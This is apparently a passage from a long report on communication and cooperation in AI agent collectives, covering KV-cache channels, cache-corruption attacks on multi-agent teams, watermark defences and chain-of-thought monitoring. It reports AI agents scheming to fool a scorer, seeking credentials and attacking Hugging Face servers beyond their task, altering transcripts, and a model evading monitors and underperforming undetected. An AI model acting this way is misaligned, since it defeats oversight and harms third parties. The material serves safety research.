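| Version trained on mathematics | 0.9810 | -0.5 points (interval includes zero) |

All four models have the same layout and tokenizer. A sender from another family, GPT-Neo, did not get through at all.

### When content does cross

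In most of the experiments where the right message made little difference, the receiver already had the question and could often answer it alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test that the receiver couldn't solve alone. They gave the sender four made-up facts, for example that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver got only a signal word and had to choose which of four names went with it.

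With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a similar but irrelevant list, it scored between 23 and 25 per cent, which is about chance. With shuffled caches, it scored 11 or 12 per cent, and about 64 per cent of its answers matched the wrong list, so it was clearly using the message even when the message was wrong. Three other models did almost as well with the sender's cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 84 to 86 per cent.

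Even a receiver that needs the information can't use it if the link doesn't deliver it. Cheng and colleagues gave the same test to the *Cache-to-Cache* fuser, with Qwen2.5-7B sending to Qwen3-8B. The receiver scored about 23 per cent with either the right or the wrong cache. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, did slightly better, with about 32 per cent for the right cache and 23 per cent for the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues used the fuser as released, so a version trained to transfer private facts might succeed.

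What the sender transmits matters too. The cache entries for a question contain nothing from the answer that follows. In Draft-KV, the sender drafts an answer and then transmits the entries for the draft. A small trained network translates them, and the receiver attends to them separately from its own cache. The network learns in three stages, first to let the receiver reproduce the sender's text, then to let it answer general questions, and finally to let it answer science questions without being misled by mismatched messages.

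On MMLU-Redux, a Qwen2.5-0.5B receiver scored 37.45 per cent alone, 78.04 per cent with the right message from Qwen3-8B and 36.40 per cent with a message about another question. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as sender, the receiver scored 28.23 points higher with the right message than with a wrong one. When Wu and colleagues sent the entries for the question instead of those for the draft, that difference fell to 0.09 points, so the draft seems to be essential.

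Much of this success may come from copying the sender's answer. The sender ends its draft by stating its chosen option, and Qwen3-8B scores 75.04 per cent by itself. A HotpotQA result is more persuasive because each model had evidence that the other lacked. Alone, the receiver scored 32.28 per cent and the sender 35.21. The receiver's score rose to 42.48 with Draft-KV and fell to 15.05 with the wrong messages. In seven of 14 such comparisons with different models, the pair scored higher than either member did alone.

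The most direct evidence that a receiver can follow a latent message comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and revise the whole text repeatedly, instead of writing one token after another. In October 2026, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, let one such model send another four vectors of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is 1 kilobyte. They tested the channel on three tasks:

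| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| One agent knows which slot to look up, the other has the table of codes | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Answer a science question from two facts, one per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

Gazzaev and colleagues predicted that changing a fact in the sender's context would change the receiver's answer to match. In the chain task, the receiver chose the answer implied by the new fact 72.9 per cent of the time, as often as it had chosen the original answer before the change. In the table task, it chose the new answer every time. A generic boost from training or extra computation can't explain why the receiver's answer follows the changed fact.

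On the science questions, the receiver scored 34.0 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, but only 8.2 points higher than with no message. The other 25.8 points come from the wrong message lowering the score. Gazzaev and colleagues also trained a separate channel for each task, partly to preserve the slot, code or answer label that the task required. Their results show that a channel can carry content, but not that it would be useful to agents without this task-specific training.

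Timing mattered more than the number of messages. In the table task, the second agent couldn't look up the code until it knew the slot, so a single exchange at the end scored 10.8 per cent. For the science questions, each agent could interpret its own fact first. One late exchange scored 87.8 per cent there, seven points higher than the score with four exchanges along the way.

### Would text have done as well?

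Even when a latent message conveys content to the receiver, text might have conveyed the same content. In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) set out to show that models can represent complex concepts that text cannot fully express. Wenzel measured the loss with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into separate features, and found that agents do lose information when they communicate in text. But according to Deng and colleagues' summary of the comparison, the latent channel matched text and never exceeded it. If so, the information lost in text made no difference to the outcome.

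In several other experiments, latent messages did no better than text. When Cheng and colleagues put the made-up facts in the receiver's prompt as text, all five models answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 15 points higher with text than with the cache. Deng and colleagues' best cache link was not statistically better than letting the receiver read the passage. The abstract on alignment matrices reports that written messages substantially outperformed latent ones in programming, which contradicts Zou and colleagues' results on MBPP+.

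Draft-KV is the main exception. It scored an average of 5.85 points higher than sending the same draft as text when both models had the question, and 6.41 points higher when each had different evidence. But Wu and colleagues trained the latent link and did not give the receiver comparable training with written drafts. Gazzaev and colleagues did not run a matched comparison with text.

None of these tests required the receiver to take in much information at once. Choosing among four options takes two bits, choosing one of ten slots takes just over three, and the answers in Deng et al. were at most four words long. A single written sentence could easily hold any of these answers.

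## Does tighter coupling make AI collectives more cooperative and less divided?

An agent is more tightly coupled to a colleague when it draws on the colleague's cache than when it reads the colleague's notes. On Queller and Strassmann's chart, tighter coupling brings a collective closer to an organism only if its members also help each other more or obstruct each other less. How much they help or obstruct each other depends partly on how much control they keep over their own states, which differs among the three kinds of coupling.

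| | Written messages | Shared store | Joined caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a member withhold its state?** | Yes, it sends only what it writes | Yes, it posts only what it chooses | Not if the system copies its whole cache |
| **Can the receiver tell whose state it is using?** | Yes, if the system attaches the sender's name | Yes, if entries have names that others can't forge | Only from content or position, unless the system adds a mark |
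| **Does the state outlast its author?** | Only in the contexts of agents that received it | Yes, for any agent that looks | Yes, while the system keeps the cache or a later agent's copy of it |
| **Can a faulty member be shut out?** | Yes, by blocking its messages | Partly: its old entries and the work based on them remain | Yes before its cache is joined; later caches already depend on it |

HiddenBench groups failed largely because members did not share decisive facts. Their members all want the right answer, so a link that discloses everything an agent has read could help them. Automatic disclosure is a risk when members have different interests. *LCGuard* (2026) treats shared caches as a channel that can leak private inputs, and alters the caches before sending them so that those inputs are harder to reconstruct.

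The links also differ in how long they last. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) uses the distinction between "solid brains", whose parts have lasting connections, as neurons do, and "liquid brains", whose parts move around and meet briefly, as ants do. A fixed line of agents that pass on their caches is closer to a solid brain, and the July message board was closer to a liquid one. Both kinds can learn, remember and solve problems, so longer-lasting links don't necessarily mean more cooperation.

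### How can integration be measured?

Most measures of integration compare a whole with its parts. Harré and colleagues count a collective as more than a set of separate agents to the extent that its information processing exceeds the sum of what its members do independently. They note several ways to calculate this.

One of them comes from research on consciousness. Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, applied integrated information, or φ, to groups of people and computers:

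$$\phi = \sum_{k} H(M_0^k \mid M_1^k) - H(X_0 \mid X_1)$$

Here $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the states of the whole group at an earlier and a later moment, and $M_0^k$ and $M_1^k$ are the states of part $k$ at the same two moments. Each $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the earlier state once the later one is known.

Suppose two agents each hold a random bit and swap bits at every step. An agent's new bit gives no information about its old one, so one bit of uncertainty remains for each agent, or 2 bits in total. The pair's new state fully determines its old state, so none remains for the pair, and φ is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each agent kept its own bit, both terms would be 0, and so would φ. If each drew a fresh random bit, both terms would be 2 and φ would again be 0.

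Engel and Malone calculated φ for 68 groups of four people from a record of who was communicating when. Some groups worked face to face and others used text chat. Groups with a higher φ tended to have a higher "collective intelligence", a score based on tasks such as brainstorming and word puzzles. The correlation was 0.40 face to face and 0.35 in chat. Across all 68 groups it was 0.37, so φ accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores.

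Engel and Malone also found a higher φ among Wikipedia editors who produced better articles, though the correlation was weak. In a sample of internet traffic, φ rose over six years even with the number of machines held constant. The traffic data record only when each machine was active, so a machine attacking another could contribute as much to φ as a machine helping it. Likewise, in the study of small groups, an argument could contribute as much as a friendly conversation. Engel and Malone say that their results don't prove that groups can be conscious, and the results don't show that groups are cooperative either.

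### Can agents be integrated without a channel?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of agents that could not communicate. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they had to find complementary roles.

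Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately, like the two coin tosses that decided the payment in the earlier example. One of the tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, and $I$ is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. A positive score means the group's error predicts its own future value better than the agents' guesses do when their individual contributions are added up.

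The score can be negative even in a closely connected group. Suppose the group's error gives one bit of information about its next error, and ten agents that copy each other each give that same bit. The formula subtracts the bit ten times, giving a score of 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl therefore also tested pairs and triplets of agents. To check whether the results were due to chance, Riedl compared the real scores with scores from data shuffled by mixing up agents' identities or shifting their guesses in time.

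Each of three conditions had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got a persona with a job and a personality. In the third, they got the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy was positive on average in all three conditions. The evidence is less clear for individual groups. Only about 3.5 per cent passed the test based on the group's error, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance at that threshold, although the combined result was highly significant.

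Only the groups told to think about others showed a stable link between the guesses of three agents and the group's next error. Even in those groups, a third agent's guess added almost no information about that error beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl suggests that agents were adjusting to the shared feedback instead of forming separate bonds with one another.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information agents have in common) predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as a sign that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation. This fits Levin's warning that parts which share too much become too similar to be useful.

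These agents had no direct channel and achieved a high score with only a public signal of one bit per round, so a high score is not evidence of a high-bandwidth channel. Riedl also cautions that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and that the results come from a single task.

### Separating shared thoughts from private ones

A score for the whole group does not show what its members have in common. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, tried to find out by looking inside the agents. They assume that a set of hidden factors, which they call thoughts, generates the agents' internal states:

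$$H_t = f(Z_t)$$

$H_t$ contains the states of all the agents before round $t$, $Z_t$ contains the thoughts, and $f$ is an unknown function. A thought belongs to an agent if changing it would change that agent's state. In one example, an agent recommends a car to the airport because of luggage and speed, while another recommends a train because of speed and punctuality. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are private.

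Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can separate the thoughts that any two agents share from those that only one of them has, and identify which agents have which thoughts. The function $f$ must be smooth and lose no information, and the agents' states must vary enough to reveal what each thought affects. Their method also favours explanations in which each thought affects few parts of the agents' states.

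They built a system called ThoughtComm on this theory:

1. It takes each agent's hidden state after the agent has written an answer, and joins these states into one long list.
2. A trained network called an autoencoder compresses the list into a smaller set of estimated thoughts, from which it can rebuild the original states.
3. The system works out which agents each thought belongs to. It gives each agent only the thoughts relevant to it, weighted by how many agents share them.
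4. A second small network turns these thoughts into vectors that the system places before the agent's next prompt.

Three agents then debated mathematics problems for two rounds. In nine of ten comparisons, ThoughtComm was more accurate than a method that trains the language models themselves to work as a team. Its agents also agreed more often in nine of the ten. But higher accuracy did not always come with more agreement. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on MATH was 93.0 per cent, against 75.8 for the rival method, while the share of unanimous answers was almost the same (95.9 against 95.8 per cent). With a DeepSeek model, ThoughtComm's accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the rival's, but its agreement was 2.2 points lower.

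It is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the thoughts. The main results don't include a test that swaps in thoughts from a different problem. Cheng and colleagues ran that kind of test on LatentMAS and found that agents often made little use of what they received. The proof doesn't settle the question, because it concerns whether thoughts can be recovered, not whether the receiver uses them. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that the method recovers the true factors in artificial data, where they knew them, but nobody knows the true factors in a real language model.

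Agents can share thoughts without sharing goals. The agents in ThoughtComm all had the same goal of solving the problem. With rival bidders at an auction, ThoughtComm might correctly identify what they have in common without making them any more cooperative.

### What happens when a member lies?

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied teams in which one member works against the rest. They adapted the 65 HiddenBench tasks so that several specialists each had part of the evidence and a coordinator gave the answer. Each specialist wrote a short statement. In one version of the team, the coordinator received only these statements, and in the other it also received the specialists' full KV caches.

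With honest specialists running on Qwen3-4B, the coordinator got 33.8 per cent of answers exactly right with caches and 23.1 per cent with text. The difference is seven questions, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero. The advantage of caches was clearer with a larger model, and with both models on 7,405 HotPotQA questions. But the text team had only short statements, whereas the caches covered everything the specialists had read.

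Brito and Baquero also measured integration by leaving out specialists one at a time. Of the 21 questions the cache team had answered correctly, 10 had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong, compared with 7 of 16 for the text team. These shares are similar (48 and 44 per cent), so there is little sign that correct answers depended more on individual members when the channel was wider.

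They then made one specialist in each team malicious. In some runs, it argued for a false answer. In others, they corrupted its cache in one of three ways or, in the text team, applied a roughly comparable disruption to its written statement. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| What the malicious specialist contributed | Cache team | Text team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing malicious | 32.3% | 23.1% |
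| Arguments for a false answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| First kind of corruption | 0.0% | 29.2% |
| Second kind of corruption | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Third kind of corruption | 35.4% | 27.7% |

Two of the three kinds of corruption reduced the cache team's accuracy to zero, even though its other specialists were honest. The third did no measurable harm. With Qwen3-8B, one of the two harmful kinds roughly halved accuracy and the other again reduced it to zero. A coordinator that reads text can ignore a page of nonsense, but a corrupted cache enters directly into the coordinator's computation.

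The lying specialist is a better example of conflict between members, but its effect was smaller and less certain. The cache team gave the specialist's preferred false answer to 27 of 65 questions, and 9 of its 21 correct answers became wrong. Some wrong answers also became right, so accuracy fell by only 9.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Every disrupted text team did better than the honest one, but only by three to six questions, which is too few to show that lying helps. The honest text team was also already weak, given that specialists working alone had scored 20.2 per cent. It gained so little from its members that it may have had little to lose when one of them lied. The experiment shows that caches can transmit severe damage, but it's a poor basis for estimating how much safer text would be in a team that used it well.

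Reading the specialists' statements was not an effective defence. A verifier that rejected specialists with suspicious statements caught 33 of the 65 liars but also rejected 89 of 188 honest specialists, and accuracy fell further, from 23.1 to 20.0 per cent. A check for abnormal caches caught the two destructive kinds of corruption every time without rejecting any honest specialists, but it missed every case of three other kinds designed to look normal. Two of these did no measurable harm, but the third reduced accuracy to 7.7 per cent.

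When the coordinator knew which member was faulty and excluded its cache, the team scored 33.8 per cent, the same as the honest team in the original comparison. The coordinator could remove a single cache because the specialists worked in parallel and their caches arrived separately. In a sequential system like LatentMAS, each cache already contains the effects of earlier ones, so removing a member would mean repeating all the work that came after it.

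### Can software police a shared cache?

Worker bees limit conflict by stopping one another from laying eggs. Such policing requires a way to recognise an offence and identify who committed it. Brito and Baquero's closest equivalent is a cryptographic signature that ties a cache to its sender, the model, the task and the sender's written statement. In tests on recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But it only protects an honest member's cache after it has been sent, and a malicious member can still sign its own corrupted cache.

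*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts the mark in the cache itself. Each agent uses a secret key to generate a faint pattern, which it adds to its cached keys and values. A checker with the same secret key can look for the pattern. In 500 runs of a four-agent LatentMAS team, the checker identified the sender at all 1,500 handovers and never accepted a wrong key. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4 per cent with the marks and 92.0 per cent without them.

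Because each agent adds to the cache without changing earlier entries, these marks also show whether an agent used what it received. The checker found the planner's mark at the end of the chain in all 500 runs when the critic worked normally, but in only 3 of 500 when the critic discarded its input and made up new content. In the second case, the critic's own mark identified it as the agent responsible.

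The marks are worse at revealing tampering than Beheshti and Xu suggest. They report "100% detection" under every attack they tested, but this means the checker still found the mark. The checker accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. One attack reduced accuracy to 1 per cent but left the score at 0.036, so the damaged cache would have passed as genuine. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because another attack reduced accuracy to 1.4 per cent and left an average score of 0.302. Caches that had merely been stored at lower precision scored slightly less, at 0.296, and still gave 93 per cent accuracy. Comparing each layer with an untouched version of the same cache did locate the damage, but a working system would not normally have that version.

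Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that their watermarks can't expose an agent that reads its input, adds a valid mark and then deliberately misleads the next agent. This is the offence that matters most if members have different interests. Policing in a bee colony also gives workers less reason to lay eggs, because the eggs are unlikely to survive, but a watermark doesn't change what an agent is trying to achieve. Watermarking also depends on an outside operator who holds the master key, whereas the bees police one another.

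### Do merged caches erase the line between agents?

In a system such as LatentMAS, cache entries arrive with no label of origin, which seems to meet Levin's condition for merging. If missing labels are what turn many cells into one self, agents that share caches might also merge and stop working against each other. This is an inference from Levin's account of gap junctions, not an experimental finding. Zheng and colleagues suggest something close to this when they compare their system to telepathy, but that system keeps track of which agent has which thought.

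Some evidence suggests that the entries in a shared cache carry information about whom they belong to. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) had one agent serve two clients with opposite goals, such as keeping money available and locking it away for growth. The clients took turns in a single conversation, so the agent kept both goals in the same KV cache. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify which client a goal belonged to from its cached entries, leaving out the entries for the client labels. At the first layer the classifiers did no better than chance, but by layer 15 they scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

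The model had therefore worked out which goal belonged to which client and recorded this in its cache, but one client's goal still sometimes influenced decisions it made for the other. In 22 per cent of 150 decisions, the agent departed from the goal of the client it was serving, although it had followed that goal when the other client was absent. In about half of these cases it chose what the other client wanted, and in the rest it compromised. Blanking out the other client's goal in part of the cache corrected 23 of 166 wrong decisions without making any right decision wrong.

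The prompts in this experiment named the clients. Caches from several agents might contain fewer clues about ownership, but the comparison with cells has other weaknesses.

**The agents keep separate instructions.** *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the receiver's cache combines the sender's entries with those for the receiver's own system prompt, the text that sets its role. A critic that receives a planner's cache still has instructions to criticise. Cells also differ in their roles, but they have no written instructions that could set them against their neighbours.

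**They also produce separate outputs.** A gap junction is open in both directions, and the same ions that leave one cell enter the next. A cache is a copy, so after sending it, the planner can continue its own work unaffected by what happens to the critic. Levin's argument that connected cells can't cheat requires harm to spread back to the cell that caused it, so the argument is weaker for agents that share caches. Brito and Baquero's malicious specialist could ruin the coordinator's answer without damaging its own state.

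**AI agents in a collective do not reproduce together.** An animal's cells pass on their genes through the same eggs or sperm, so a cell that damages the body usually hurts its own chances of passing on its genes. Developers can copy a model whether or not a particular team of its instances succeeded. Training agents on their team's results would give them something closer to a shared fate, whatever the bandwidth between them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite experiments in which one overall program adjusts the rewards of selfish learners until their interests align, which produces cooperation without a wider channel.

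Joined caches therefore resemble gap junctions in how information arrives, but not in the ways that would give agents a reason to cooperate.

### Is it the channel or the common training?

The agents that are easiest to connect through caches are also the most alike. If copies that share caches cooperate better than a mixed team that exchanges text, the reason could be the copies' common training rather than the shared caches. The same uncertainty applies to the July agents, most of which ran on one model.

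Shared training does not guarantee cooperation. Brito and Baquero's lying specialists ran on the same model as the honest ones and worked against them because they were instructed to. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes agents with conflicting goals that compete, claim false identities and manipulate their groups, though it doesn't say whether they were copies of one model. Shared training may make agents cooperate by default, but a conflicting instruction could still override that default. Researchers would have to compare groups of copies with groups of different models over the same kind of link to separate the effect of shared training from that of the channel.

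Two of these experiments come close to varying the channel among agents with different goals. Brito and Baquero gave a specialist a hostile aim and ran the team with both caches and text. But they fixed that aim in advance, so sharing a cache could not make the specialist more cooperative, and they measured the coordinator's accuracy rather than how the members treated one another.

Gupta and colleagues compared a continuing cache with one that the model rebuilt from the conversation's text. The clients' goals interfered in both cases. With the rebuilt cache, the agent chose the other client's option in 2.6 per cent of early decisions and in 7.7 to 15.8 per cent of later ones. Gupta and colleagues don't attribute differences between the two versions to the cache, because the versions also formatted the conversation differently. Their experiment involved one agent with two clients, not two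 agents with opposed goals.

Neither experiment tested the effect of changing only the channel between several agents that had opposed goals and were free to help or obstruct each other. So there is no direct evidence yet that tighter coupling reduces conflict among AI agents.

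## Can people follow a collective that reasons in text?

An engineer who wants to know why a collective acted can start with what its agents wrote. That includes their messages, their entries in shared stores and each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. This record makes the collective legible only if it meets three conditions:

- people can work out what the words mean;
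- the words reflect what drove the action;
- the record is small enough for people to understand as a whole.

Writing a record in words makes it fairly easy to read, but does much less to make it faithful or short. Suppose the repairing agent from the earlier examples writes, "I'm cutting passwords to 20 characters because of the database limit." Anyone can read this, but it is misleading if the agent made the change to get its code past a test. Even if it is true, it won't help an engineer who has ten million other lines to read and doesn't know which one matters.

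### Shorthand and drift from ordinary language

The agents that shared a message board in July 2026 wrote in a compressed kind of English. One of them opened the board by creating a folder with this name:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Wijk and colleagues give the context needed to understand the entry, in which the agent is asking for ideas. The letters "zz" bring the entry to the top of a list that sorts names in reverse alphabetical order. PHASEONE is short for the program the agent had to break into, and ARV010841 is the flaw it had to use. "No consumer" means no other part of the program uses what the faulty code produces, so the flaw can't reveal the hidden data.

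Even the investigators misread some of this language. They first thought PHASEONE in later messages meant a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They never worked out two phrases in another message. When they paraphrased the agents' private reasoning, they marked parts of it as uncertain.

The channel explains some of the compression, since a folder name has room for only a line or two. But the agents also dropped articles and pronouns in their chains of thought, where that limit didn't apply. Training may be another cause. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, warns that a model may drift away from legible English if its training rewards only correct results, because such a reward doesn't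 favour reasoning that people can understand. A penalty for long reasoning could also lead a model to skip important steps.

A collective can also develop its own vocabulary. On the July board, agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the hidden data in a way it thought would disqualify it. They called the scorer "causal" because they believed it checked how they had obtained the data. Someone who reads only one message may not notice that these words have special meanings. New agents could learn the terms from the board, and a human who arrives later has to do the same.

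One easy way to detect such drift is to have another language model grade the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for scoring legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, a narrower sense than the one used here. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A grader may give high scores to shorthand that people can't follow, so its scores need to be checked against human readers' judgments. Even a clear and complete argument may not be the one that led the model to act.

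### Does a chain of thought show why an agent acted?

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. In a standard model, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for the layers therefore has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, since models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models caught misbehaving in tests have written things like "Let's hack".

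Neither reason guarantees a faithful record. A model that needs to write down some of its reasoning may still keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. It could in principle also use ordinary words with meanings that people can't decode, though Korbak and colleagues think training on human text makes this unlikely by default. A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is an even weaker guarantee, because a model that knows someone is reading may write less.

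Researchers have since measured how useful chains of thought are for catching misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, gives a second model, the monitor, some of what an agent produced and asks whether the agent misbehaved. It multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of innocent behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

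Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought also tended to be easier to monitor. These results support reading an agent's reasoning, but they concern whether a monitor can detect a known kind of misbehaviour. A chain of thought can contain enough clues for that and still leave out much of what caused the agent's behaviour.

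Newer results are less encouraging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

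OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The last figure is hard to interpret because, if the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor would receive fewer of them even if it misbehaved just as often.

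Monitorability may also have decreased when the model isn't trying to evade monitors. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary that quotes the system card, says that monitorability fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations and that the card covers conditions with and without an incentive to evade. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower" monitorability at most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context.

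One possible reason is that Astra needs to write less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without any written reasoning, the model can complete tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes with a 50% success rate. It also gives a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. In earlier work with data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. As this horizon grows, fewer tasks require a model to write out its reasoning.

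The model's architecture may contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which hidden states pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. A 36-layer model that looped through its layers three times would run 108 layers in sequence for each token, so less reasoning would have to pass through the text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the position paper, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

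The necessity argument is stronger between agents than within one. If agents can communicate only in text, they can't share hidden states, so anything one agent tells another has to appear in a message or a file. A complete set of messages and files therefore contains everything the agents told each other, but not why an agent wrote a message or acted on it. Dividing up work could still reduce written reasoning. A plan that one agent could complete only by reasoning in writing for hours might split into half-hour pieces, which several agents could do without writing down their reasons. These experiments didn't test that possibility.

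In the July incident, the agents were open about much of their reasoning, even though they wanted to fool a scorer that they thought would read their transcripts. In their chains of thought, they wrote out their plans for fooling it and wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents were so unconcerned about their reasoning, but suggest that it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. OpenAI says that it avoids putting strong pressure on chains of thought so that they stay informative and legible.

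This openness is good evidence that the agents knew what they were doing, but weaker evidence that they had no other motives. Wijk and colleagues found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but they based this largely on what the agents wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same limitation when it reports how often the model thinks about how it will be graded. A revision on 9 September emphasized more strongly that the measurement covers only thoughts that appear in the chain of thought.

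### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. At ten seconds each, one person could read the roughly 63,000 messages in about 175 hours, or a little over four working weeks. But the investigators found that messages were hard to interpret without knowing what their writers and readers had been doing, and that information was in the transcripts.

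If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would total 2.6 billion, or roughly two billion words. A person working full-time and reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents. The investigators used about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes.

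The bottleneck then moved to the analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and they often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. They had little time to read the results on large joint projects and team structures, although these were the most directly about how the collective worked.

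Wijk and colleagues call the AI agents they relied on "often-unreliable" and give several examples:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A third described an attacker's proposed code change without making clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive.

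When the investigators asked another agent to review the third case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but couldn't rule this out. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

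The investigation still has some value despite these problems. The researchers checked many passages themselves, and some of the main findings rest on simple counts or on messages that anyone can now read. Claims about motives and how impressive the cooperation was depend more on the AI readers' judgement. Wijk and colleagues think careful people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. A faster AI reader from a different developer might make different mistakes, which would at least allow a comparison.

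Outside readers can see much less. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, for intellectual property reasons. The private version had more than a hundred, and the published report paraphrases some of those it doesn't quote.

### Finding a cause in someone else's transcript

When an agent working alone does something strange, its transcript normally contains its instructions and what it read and wrote. In a collective, the cause may be a message that another agent wrote days earlier for a different purpose. Grinbaum concludes that an explanation based on one agent is always incomplete.

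The attack on Hugging Face shows that an event's causes can go back days. The attack escalated on 11 July, once agents could read on the board how to get into the company's servers, but agents had begun looking for access two days earlier. The agent that founded the board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others about getting access, and some of them started looking for credentials. A coordinating agent probably assigned this search to the agent that found the credentials, but the investigators couldn't confirm this. When the way into the servers appeared on the board, the same coordinator abandoned its previous project and posted an alert.

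The transcript of an agent that joined at the end might show only that it read about a promising opportunity and took it. The founder's transcript contains a request that looks fairly minor by itself. Neither transcript contains the full sequence of events.

Readers also needed several transcripts to follow some plans. One agent first suggested the experiments that reported on the scorer after an agent had stopped running. The idea faded until a coordinator took it up and gave it to three other agents in turn. They recruited volunteers, and about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer get the method working. Someone who read only that volunteer's transcript could see the experiment but would miss much of how the group arrived at it.

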